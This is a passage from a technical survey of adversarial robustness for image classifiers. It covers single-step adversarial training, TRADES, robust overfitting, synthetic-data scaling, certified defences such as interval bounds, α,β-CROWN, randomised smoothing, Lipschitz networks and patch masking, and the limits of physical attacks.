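Attacking with one step, as Goodfellow's group did in 2014, saves time but can miss adversarial examples. In the earlier one-variable example, a single full step passed over all of them, so training against that step alone would never correct the errors between its start and end points.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared several versions of single-step training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

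| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

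A random start raised accuracy under PGD attack from zero to 44%. Training failed again with a step of 16/255, which is large enough to move every pixel to the perturbation limit from any starting point. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

A random start makes the perturbations more varied and shorter, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes its benefit to the shortening. With a step of ε, about half of the pixels reach the edge of the budget and the others stop short of it, so the perturbation has roughly 82% of its full L2 length. The attack's linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. At larger budgets, however, a random start no longer prevents the collapse. A random start may also only delay the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it came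 at about the 20th pass through the training images without a random start and at about the 70th with one.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one pass through the data and the next. Pan repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, and the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training, so a developer who tracked only those two measures would have seen nothing wrong. Even a three-step PGD test was misleading, because it showed robust accuracy rising to 86%.

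Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Training therefore did almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points.

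Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.5% robust accuracy, matching multi-step training with averaged weights while using about half the computation. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset fails for the plain single-step method because the average drifts along with the weights.

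### TRADES

The objective of Mądry and colleagues uses only the altered images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the mistakes of a classifier under attack into two kinds:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that a permitted perturbation can push across the class boundary. RobustBench reports that their CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 15.1% of clean images and that attacks change its answer on another 31.8%, for a robust error of 46.9%.

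Their method, TRADES, has one term in the loss for each kind of error. Writing p(x) for the list of class probabilities the network gives for x, the loss is

J(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(p(x), p(x + δ)),

where D measures how far apart the two lists are. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer before and after the attack, whether or not that answer is right, and so pushes the boundary away from the images. The developer chooses β. At zero the method is ordinary training, and a very large β favours a network that gives the same answer to everything.

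TRADES won a 2018 adversarial-vision competition against about 2,000 submissions. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack later lowered this figure to 53.1%, a small correction compared with those for many other defences of the time.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for longer than necessary does a great deal of harm in adversarial training, though it seldom does much in ordinary deep learning. After a certain point, the network gets better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting attacks on new ones. They observed this robust overfitting on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in both the L∞ and L2 norms. Catastrophic overfitting is a different problem caused by a training attack that is too weak, whereas robust overfitting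 also occurs with strong attacks.

Rice and colleagues tried several standard remedies, and none on its own did significantly better than stopping early. Early stopping also matched the gains from almost all recent improvements to adversarial training. The leaderboard scores are similarly close, at 53.4% for their network and 53.1% for TRADES, although their network was twice as wide. Much of the apparent progress of those years may therefore have come from stopping training at a better time.

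Averaging the weights over the course of training also improves robustness, with little extra computation. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, it raised the robust accuracy of an 18-layer network from 44.3% to 50.5%.

### Real and synthetic extra images

The theorem by Schmidt and colleagues suggested that robustness needs more training images than accuracy does, and extra images have produced the largest gains. RobustBench lists two networks of identical design from the same 2020 paper. The one trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a robust accuracy of 57.1%, and the one also trained on additional photographs has 65.9%. Some of the extra images can be unlabeled, because the second term of TRADES doesn't use labels.

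Developers can also generate the images. The next table shows three networks of one design (WideResNet-28-10) whose designers trained them partly on synthetic pictures.

| Year | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 million | 87.3% | 60.7% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| 2023 | 20 million, from a better generator | 92.4% | 67.3% |

The better generator raised accuracy more than the hundredfold increase in images did, even though it supplied only a fifth as many images as the larger 2021 set contained. The training methods also differed in other ways, so the generator may not account for all of the gain. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the effect of image quality more directly, using seven sets of synthetic images that ranged from poor to statistically nearly indistinguishable from real CIFAR-10 photographs. Better images lowered the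 loss at every level of computing power and made each additional image more useful.

### CIFAR-10 accuracy since 2017

The following entries from RobustBench trace the main advances at ε = 8/255. (TRADES used a very slightly smaller budget.)

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | training against PGD | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% |
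| 2019 | unlabelled extra images | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | a larger network and extra images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a network sized by scaling laws | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The network in the last row, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still first in April 2026, when the leaderboard had no entries from after 2024. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to the finished network to suppress small variations in its internal values, briefly seemed to improve on it, with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack that approximates the gradient of the added operation lowered this to 73.1%, below the original network's 73.7%. *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust and ordinary networks from July 2026, nevertheless lists MeanSparse as the most robust model at 75.3%.

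Much recent work uses smaller networks because experiments on them take less compute. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a module that rescales a network's internal signals. The module raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack, and from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20 steps of PGD. The PGD gain was about three times as large, so reporting PGD alone would have overstated the improvement. Weight averaging achieved twice the AutoAttack gain on another ResNet-18 with nearly the same starting accuracy, though under different training settings.

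### Scaling laws and the limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power could close the remaining gap. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas to the results. With images of perfect quality, one of their formulas for the loss is

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second. E remains however large both become.

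The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between the size of the network and the number of images. With good images, the two should grow at roughly the same rate. By this standard, the best earlier network, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one with 79 million weights using the same amount of computation and reached 71.6%, about a point higher. Their record network used more computation.

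The same formulas predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use. The largest training run in the study used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates to almost a billion times more compute. It also assumes current methods, so a more efficient one would change the estimate.

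To find out where the limit might come from, three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the team's best network. Assuming the other 7,371 images would all be labelled correctly, accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5% for the humans on average and 85.3% for GPT-4.

The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the altered picture no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Invalid images are therefore not adversarial examples in the usual sense. Excluding them raises the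 network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and average human accuracy to 96.5%.

The close match between the human average and the predicted limit may be partly luck, because the average comes from only three people, all members of the research team. It also depends on which images fooled one network, while the predicted limit comes from loss curves. The invalid images are still strong evidence that 8/255 is too large a perturbation budget for some 32-by-32-pixel images. To score 100% on this benchmark, a network would have to give some images labels that people would reject.

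### Harder datasets

Progress on CIFAR-10 has not carried over fully to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard had a clean accuracy of 75.2% and a robust accuracy of 42.7%, at the same budget of 8/255.

On ImageNet, researchers usually test with smaller perturbations. Wong and colleagues trained a network in 12 hours that classified 43% of images correctly under PGD at ε = 2/255. *VanillaBench* lists 30 ImageNet networks at ε = 4/255, with an average robust accuracy of 46.7%.

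Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, improved robustness by replacing the first stage of modern networks, which cuts the picture into patches, with convolutions. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, relied mainly on size, training a network with about a billion weights on about a billion images. The network reached 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. This is nearly as high as the best result on CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes, but the budgets and the amounts of training data are very different.

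### The cost in clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues with the first theoretical argument for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The paper uses an imaginary dataset in which one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and an attacker cannot change it much. Many weak features each correlate only slightly with the label, but together they identify it almost perfectly. An attacker with a small L∞ budget can shift every weak feature so that it correlates with the opposite label.

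A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better on clean data, a classifier must sometimes rely on the weak features over the strong one, and an attacker controls the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − q has a robust accuracy of at most 19q, so one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

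Zhang and colleagues gave a starker example, in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between two classes in intervals of width ε. A perfectly accurate classifier exists, but an attacker can always fool it by shifting the input by at most ε into the other class. A classifier that gives every input the same label is right half the time, and an attacker can't change its answer.

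Critics doubt that real images resemble these constructions. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that in common image collections, pictures from different classes are more than 2ε apart at the usual budgets. Some classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on those pictures, and the trade-off would come from the training methods. The invalid images found by Bartoldson and colleagues complicate this argument. Even when two photographs are far apart, an altered picture within ε of one can look like the other's class, so some conflict between accuracy and robustness may be unavoidable at 8/255.

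Results since 2019 partly support the critics, because clean and robust accuracy have risen together. But robust networks still make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* measured the difference for the 186 robust models on four RobustBench leaderboards. The last column below covers the 90 that could be compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture.

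| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy, all robust models | Mean robust accuracy, all robust models | Clean accuracy lost, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

These averages include many old networks, so they overstate how much clean accuracy a developer would lose by using the best current methods. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.7% clean accuracy. But many robust networks were trained on millions of extra images that the ordinary networks didn't have, so even comparing identical architectures can understate the loss.

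A buyer might care more about how a robust network compares with the best ordinary classifier available than with a matched one. The best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate, so a robust network with 93.7% accuracy makes more than twelve times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Fasfous and colleagues found that adversarial training can also make a network more sensitive to hardware faults. Some designers recover clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, one such combination, has 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy.

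### Other norms and other budgets

Training against one kind of perturbation gives limited protection against others. The usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, and each allows changes that the other rules out. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An attacker who stays within the L2 limit can change a single value by half the brightness range, about 16 times the L∞ limit. Even perfect robustness at 8/255 in L∞ would guarantee robustness only up to 0.031 in L2.

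Two linear classifiers show why training for robustness under one norm can reduce robustness under another. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels. Classifier A puts a weight of 1 on one pixel and ignores the rest, while classifier B gives every pixel a weight of 0.01. The table shows how far an attacker can move each score. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes.

| Attacker's budget | Classifier A, one pixel | Classifier B, all pixels |
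|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in L∞ | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 in L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in L1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

Training against L∞ attacks favours classifiers like A, which are the most exposed to L1 attacks. The early spam filters with more even weights were closer to B, which is safer against attackers who change only a few words. Deep networks are more complicated, but the same conflict between relying on a few inputs and relying on many exists in them.

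Robustness may also end abruptly at the budget used in training. The objective doesn't count errors on perturbations larger than ε, so the class boundary can lie just beyond that distance. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained at ε = 0.3, did well at smaller L∞ budgets but lost accuracy sharply soon after 0.3. It kept good accuracy under L2 perturbations as large as 4.5, but they measured the L2 accuracy only with PGD, which can miss adversarial examples when gradients are masked.

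The differences are large when testers combine several kinds of attack. Talluri reports a 23.5-point gap between the average robustness of leading CIFAR-10 models across norms and their worst-case robustness. His review also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 study that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these, the models did worse than random guessing.

A developer can train a network against attacks in several norms, but each one adds more gradient computations. Better architectures and larger training runs offer some protection against attacks left out of training. Singh and colleagues trained their networks against L∞ attacks but not L1 or L2 attacks, yet changing the networks' first stage helped even more against L1 and L2 attacks than against L∞ attacks. Wang reports gains of about 14 points in L2 and 13 in L1 on ImageNet, also without training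 against either.

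## Proving that no small change alters the answer

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes a model's answer on a given image. It rules out even the adversarial examples that an attack would fail to find.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no small change alters the answer. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

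*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods from conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a harmful perturbation exists. A conservative method either proves that none exists or gives no verdict, and it may give no verdict even when none exists.

### Calculating with intervals

The 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a photograph are too many to check one by one, so interval bound propagation treats them all together by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. It starts with the lowest and highest value that each pixel may take, then works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron can produce, layer by layer.

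Take a neuron with two inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂).

Both pixels are 0.5 and the L∞ budget is 0.1, so each can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The sum inside the brackets is lowest when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6, which gives 10 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.6 = −2. It is highest when the two values are swapped, which gives +2. The ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2 for every perturbation within the budget.

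In general, a first-layer sum can move by at most ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) in either direction, just like the score of a linear classifier.

Now add a second neuron, h₂ = ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂ + 1), which lies between 0 and 3, and let the margin of the correct class be

m = h₁ − h₂ + 1.2.

On the unaltered image, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, so the margin is 0.2 and the answer is correct. The interval method must use the worst value of each neuron, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 3, which gives a margin of −1.8, so it cannot certify the image. But these two values never occur together, because h₂ reaches 3 only when x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, where h₁ = 2. The interval method ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same pixels, and in a deep network this makes the bounds looser with each layer.

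### Straight-line bounds and branching

Tighter methods keep that record by bounding each neuron with a straight line instead of a constant. Write s for 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ranges from −2 to 2. Then

h₁ ≥ αs for any α between 0 and 1, and h₂ ≤ 0.75s + 1.5.

The second line joins the values of h₂ at the two ends of its range, and the bent ReLU curve never rises above it. Putting both lines into the formula for the margin gives

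m ≥ (α − 0.75)s − 0.3.

With α = 0 the bound is −1.8, no better than the one from intervals. With α = 1 it is −0.8. With α = 0.75 the terms in s cancel and the bound is −0.3, the best these lines can give. The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, finds good slopes by gradient ascent.

A bound of −0.3 still fails to certify the image, so the verifier splits the problem in two at s = 0, where the first neuron bends. If s ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.2. If s ≥ 0, then h₁ = s and h₂ = s + 1, so the margin is exactly 0.2. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. This procedure is called branch and bound, and the β in the verifier's name refers to an efficient way of adding conditions such as s ≤ 0 to the straight-line bounds.

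Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 splits can produce over a million. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues describe verification as NP-complete and slow. Their addition to α,β-CROWN discards parts of the input range that the bounds have already settled. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this more than halved the running time on a set of controller-stability problems.

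### The 2026 verification competition

α,β-CROWN won the annual competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2025, and it won again in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The problems went well beyond image classifiers and included networks that issue collision warnings to aircraft.

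| Tool | Score in the main track | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 544 | 1,007 |

Vibecheck, a new entry, came a close second. Its two developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs a PGD attack and then tries straight-line bounds without branching. It found most of the counterexamples that the winner found but little more than a quarter as many proofs. Part of that gap may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

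### Networks trained to be provable

Bounds on an ordinary network are usually too loose to certify anything, so developers train networks to be easier to certify. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) is an early example of this kind of training, which computes interval bounds for each image and lowers the highest loss that those bounds allow. The intervals can only overestimate the highest loss within the budget, whereas the attacks used in adversarial training can only underestimate it.

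Ladner and colleagues' competition included six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a later method that mixes the two losses. The table shows the four for CIFAR-10. Before supplying these networks, a colleague of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, for up to 1,000 seconds each. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, giving the highest that true robust accuracy could be.

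| Network and L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |

At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may still be the more robust of the two. The comparison will remain uncertain until a verifier resolves the remaining images.

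At 8/255 the best adversarially trained network keeps 73.7% accuracy under attack, about twice the certified figure. Loose proofs explain almost none of this difference, because the verifier left only 1.3% of the images undecided. Unless the attacks on the adversarially trained network missed many adversarial examples, the provable networks are less robust. Their clean accuracy is also more than 35 points lower. Training for tight bounds restricts what a network can learn. Cohen and colleagues mention an early method that restricted networks so heavily that many of their weights became exactly zero.

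### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class that f(x + η) returns most often,

where η is bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Others had proposed the technique and proved weaker guarantees for it. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the vote alone can justify.

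Suppose f returns the winning class on a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the whole cloud of copies by δ. Many different networks could have produced the share p, and the one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that network the winning share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The share stays above one half as long as

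‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

If the majority answer stays the same even for the worst possible network, it also stays the same for the actual one. Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error has the same form, but it holds only if the boundary near the image is flat. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the network. The guarantee applies to g, but f on its own remains as easy to fool as before.

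Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound. Suppose σ = 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label. The true share could still be slightly below 1. If it were p, the chance of 1,000 matching labels would be p¹⁰⁰⁰, and at 99.9% confidence the bound is the value that makes this chance 0.001:

p = 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931.

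This is 2.46 standard deviations on the bell curve, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.46 ≈ 1.23. If ten of the copies had received another label, the radius would be about 0.99. The radius grows slowly as copies are added, and 100,000 copies that all received the same label would raise it to about 1.91.

The certificate is therefore statistical, with a chance of up to one in a thousand that the radius is too large. To avoid biasing the estimate, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning class and a fresh 100,000 to estimate its share. They also trained f on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones.

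Certifying one ImageNet photograph this way took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius, which cannot change the majority but may bring the vote so close that the classifier abstains most of the time.

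### Networks with a limited slope

A third kind of certificate comes from limiting how fast a network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than Kd. For a classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of f(x), the answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

|f(x)|/K.

An output of 0.8 with K = 1 gives a radius of 0.8. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on ten years of this work, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that computing the certificate takes only one pass through the network. The certificate is also deterministic, so it carries no risk of sampling error.

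A small K that is certain to hold is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K, but often one too large to be useful. Ten layers that can each double a distance give K = 1,024, even if no input is ever stretched by all ten. Designers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances. Each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, as does any sequence of them.

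Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most of these networks stayed small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced the computation with an update rule that moves each matrix directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. They also replaced convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with operations that shift part of the image by one position. They proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, with or without a change of sign. Their largest network, with two billion weights, reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, up from 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison.

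### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Smoothing still gives much higher figures at that radius. Most of its progress since 2019 has come from better components. A method that Carlini and others published in 2022 uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean each copy before passing it to a strong ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reran this method at two noise levels.

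| Method | Clean accuracy | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1 | L2 radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best noise level for each radius | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, noise chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, Lipschitz network | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – |

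The zero in the second row follows from the formula. With 10,000 copies and σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 1.6. More noise allows larger radii but degrades the image, which lowers accuracy everywhere else.

Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with two smoothed networks. The first chooses a noise level for the image, and the second classifies the image at that level. The certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, because beyond the first network's radius an attacker might change the noise level. The method does better than an earlier one with adjustable noise at radii 0.5 and 1. Its gain over fixed noise is less clear, because σ = 0.5 does better at both of those radii and σ = 1 does better at radius 2. Its advantage is that a single classifier gives reasonable results at all three radii.

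In the L2 norm, certified accuracy also trails accuracy under attack, though by less than in L∞. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, diffusion denoising with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 57.0%. The robust models on the public leaderboard average 76.4% under attack at the same radius.

### What a radius of 1 allows

An L2 radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value by the full brightness range, or 100 values by 25 levels out of 255 each. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, the radius covers a change of only 1/388 per value (388 is the square root of 150,528), or about two thirds of one brightness level. An L2 certificate would need a radius of about 12 to cover an L∞ budget of 8/255.

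The certificates in the ImageNet table therefore do not conflict with the success of L∞ attacks at 8/255, because they cover a different and, for such attacks, far smaller set of changes. Cohen and colleagues showed that bell-curve noise leads naturally to the L2 norm. If the vote is all that is known about the network, the perturbations that a proof can rule out form exactly an L2 ball. They suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms.

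### Masks against patches

Certificates for small changes don't cover an attacker who puts a sticker on an object, because the sticker can change a small area by any amount. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels fills 2% of an ImageNet photograph, but the L2 size of the change can reach 55. Certified patch defences therefore assume a limit on the area of the change rather than on its size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes the goal as a lower bound on performance that holds for any patch content and any permitted position.

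PatchCleanser, the usual point of comparison, covers parts of the image with a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever it is. The defence classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer, which must be right if the classifier is right when the patch is hidden. If some answers differ from the majority, the defence returns to each mask that produced one and adds each mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time. It returns a dissenting answer only if that answer stays the same under every second mask.

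The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. The network will then classify an attacked image correctly whenever one mask hides the patch, whatever second mask is added. A wrong dissenting answer is rejected because one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the right answer. With 36 masks, the check takes 666 passes through the network for each image, 36 for single masks and 630 for pairs.

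*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that number of passes and shows that PatchCleanser's results depend heavily on the network that classifies the masked images. Against patches covering 2.4% of a road-sign image, PatchCleanser could certify only 1.7% of test images with one ordinary network and 4.8% with another. The networks had not been trained on masked signs and often misclassified them. Training on masked signs raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 2.4 percentage points. The experiment used 2,000 test images and trained each network only once, but gains of more than 50 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

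Another, easier option is to certify only that the system will detect a patch, not that it will recover the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a detector that could certify nearly every image it classified correctly. However, a car that receives an alarm instead of a label still needs a procedure for responding to the sign.

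### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round. Near a class boundary, the rounded network can give a different answer from the exact one, and two machines can give different answers because they add the same numbers in a different order. PyRAT accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

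Rounding has also caused trouble for the competition's organisers. They used to accept counterexamples that broke a constraint by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference calculation also rounds.

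Verifiers are programs and have bugs. In 2026 NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one and Vibecheck none. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, so some of the competition's problems have hidden counterexamples that PGD seldom finds, to expose tools that declare these problems safe. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to write out its proof for a separate program to check.

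A certificate also applies only to the weights that the verifier checked. If a hardware fault replaces θ with θ + Δ, the proof does not cover the running network.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, whether or not it is right. Researchers can exclude wrong answers from certified accuracy because they know the labels of their test images, but a system in use receives inputs without labels, so wrong answers can't be excluded in this way.

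Suppose a classifier can certify its label for a photograph of a panda up to radius 1, and an attacker changes the photograph by 3. The classifier receives only the altered image, labels it "gibbon", and may correctly certify that no further change of size 1 would alter that wrong label. A certificate on an incoming image is therefore no evidence that the image is unaltered.

*MRCert* (2026) describes a similar danger with certificates for images that may already contain a patch. If a defence misclassifies the clean image, an attacker may be able to craft a patched version that receives both a wrong label and a certificate. One rival defence in its comparison had about 10 points lower clean accuracy on ImageNet, which leaves more images open to this attack.

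The perturbation budget can also be too large. A network certified at 8/255 would have to keep the original label even on the altered CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson's team judged invalid.

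## Adversarial inputs in deployed systems

An attacker who edits an image file sets the exact value of every pixel the network receives, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only the sticker. The network's input also depends on the camera's position, the lighting and how the printer reproduced the colours, and much of this changes from one video frame to the next.

### From image files to physical objects

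Distance limits how fine the attacker's pattern can be. An object's width in the picture, in pixels, is roughly

focal length × real width / distance,

with the focal length also in pixels. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 76 cm wide covers 76 pixels at 10 metres and 25 pixels at 30 metres. Each pixel averages over about 1 cm of the sign at the shorter distance and 3 cm at the longer one, so a pattern of 1 cm dots that the camera can just make out at 10 metres blurs into grey at 30.

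A camera at the side of the road views a printed adversarial pattern at an angle, which makes it look squeezed. A passing cloud can change the brightness by far more than 8/255, a common limit on pixel changes in digital attacks. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, so some attackers add a penalty for unprintable colours to the loss. Most physical attacks make visible changes to a limited area, with no limit on their strength.

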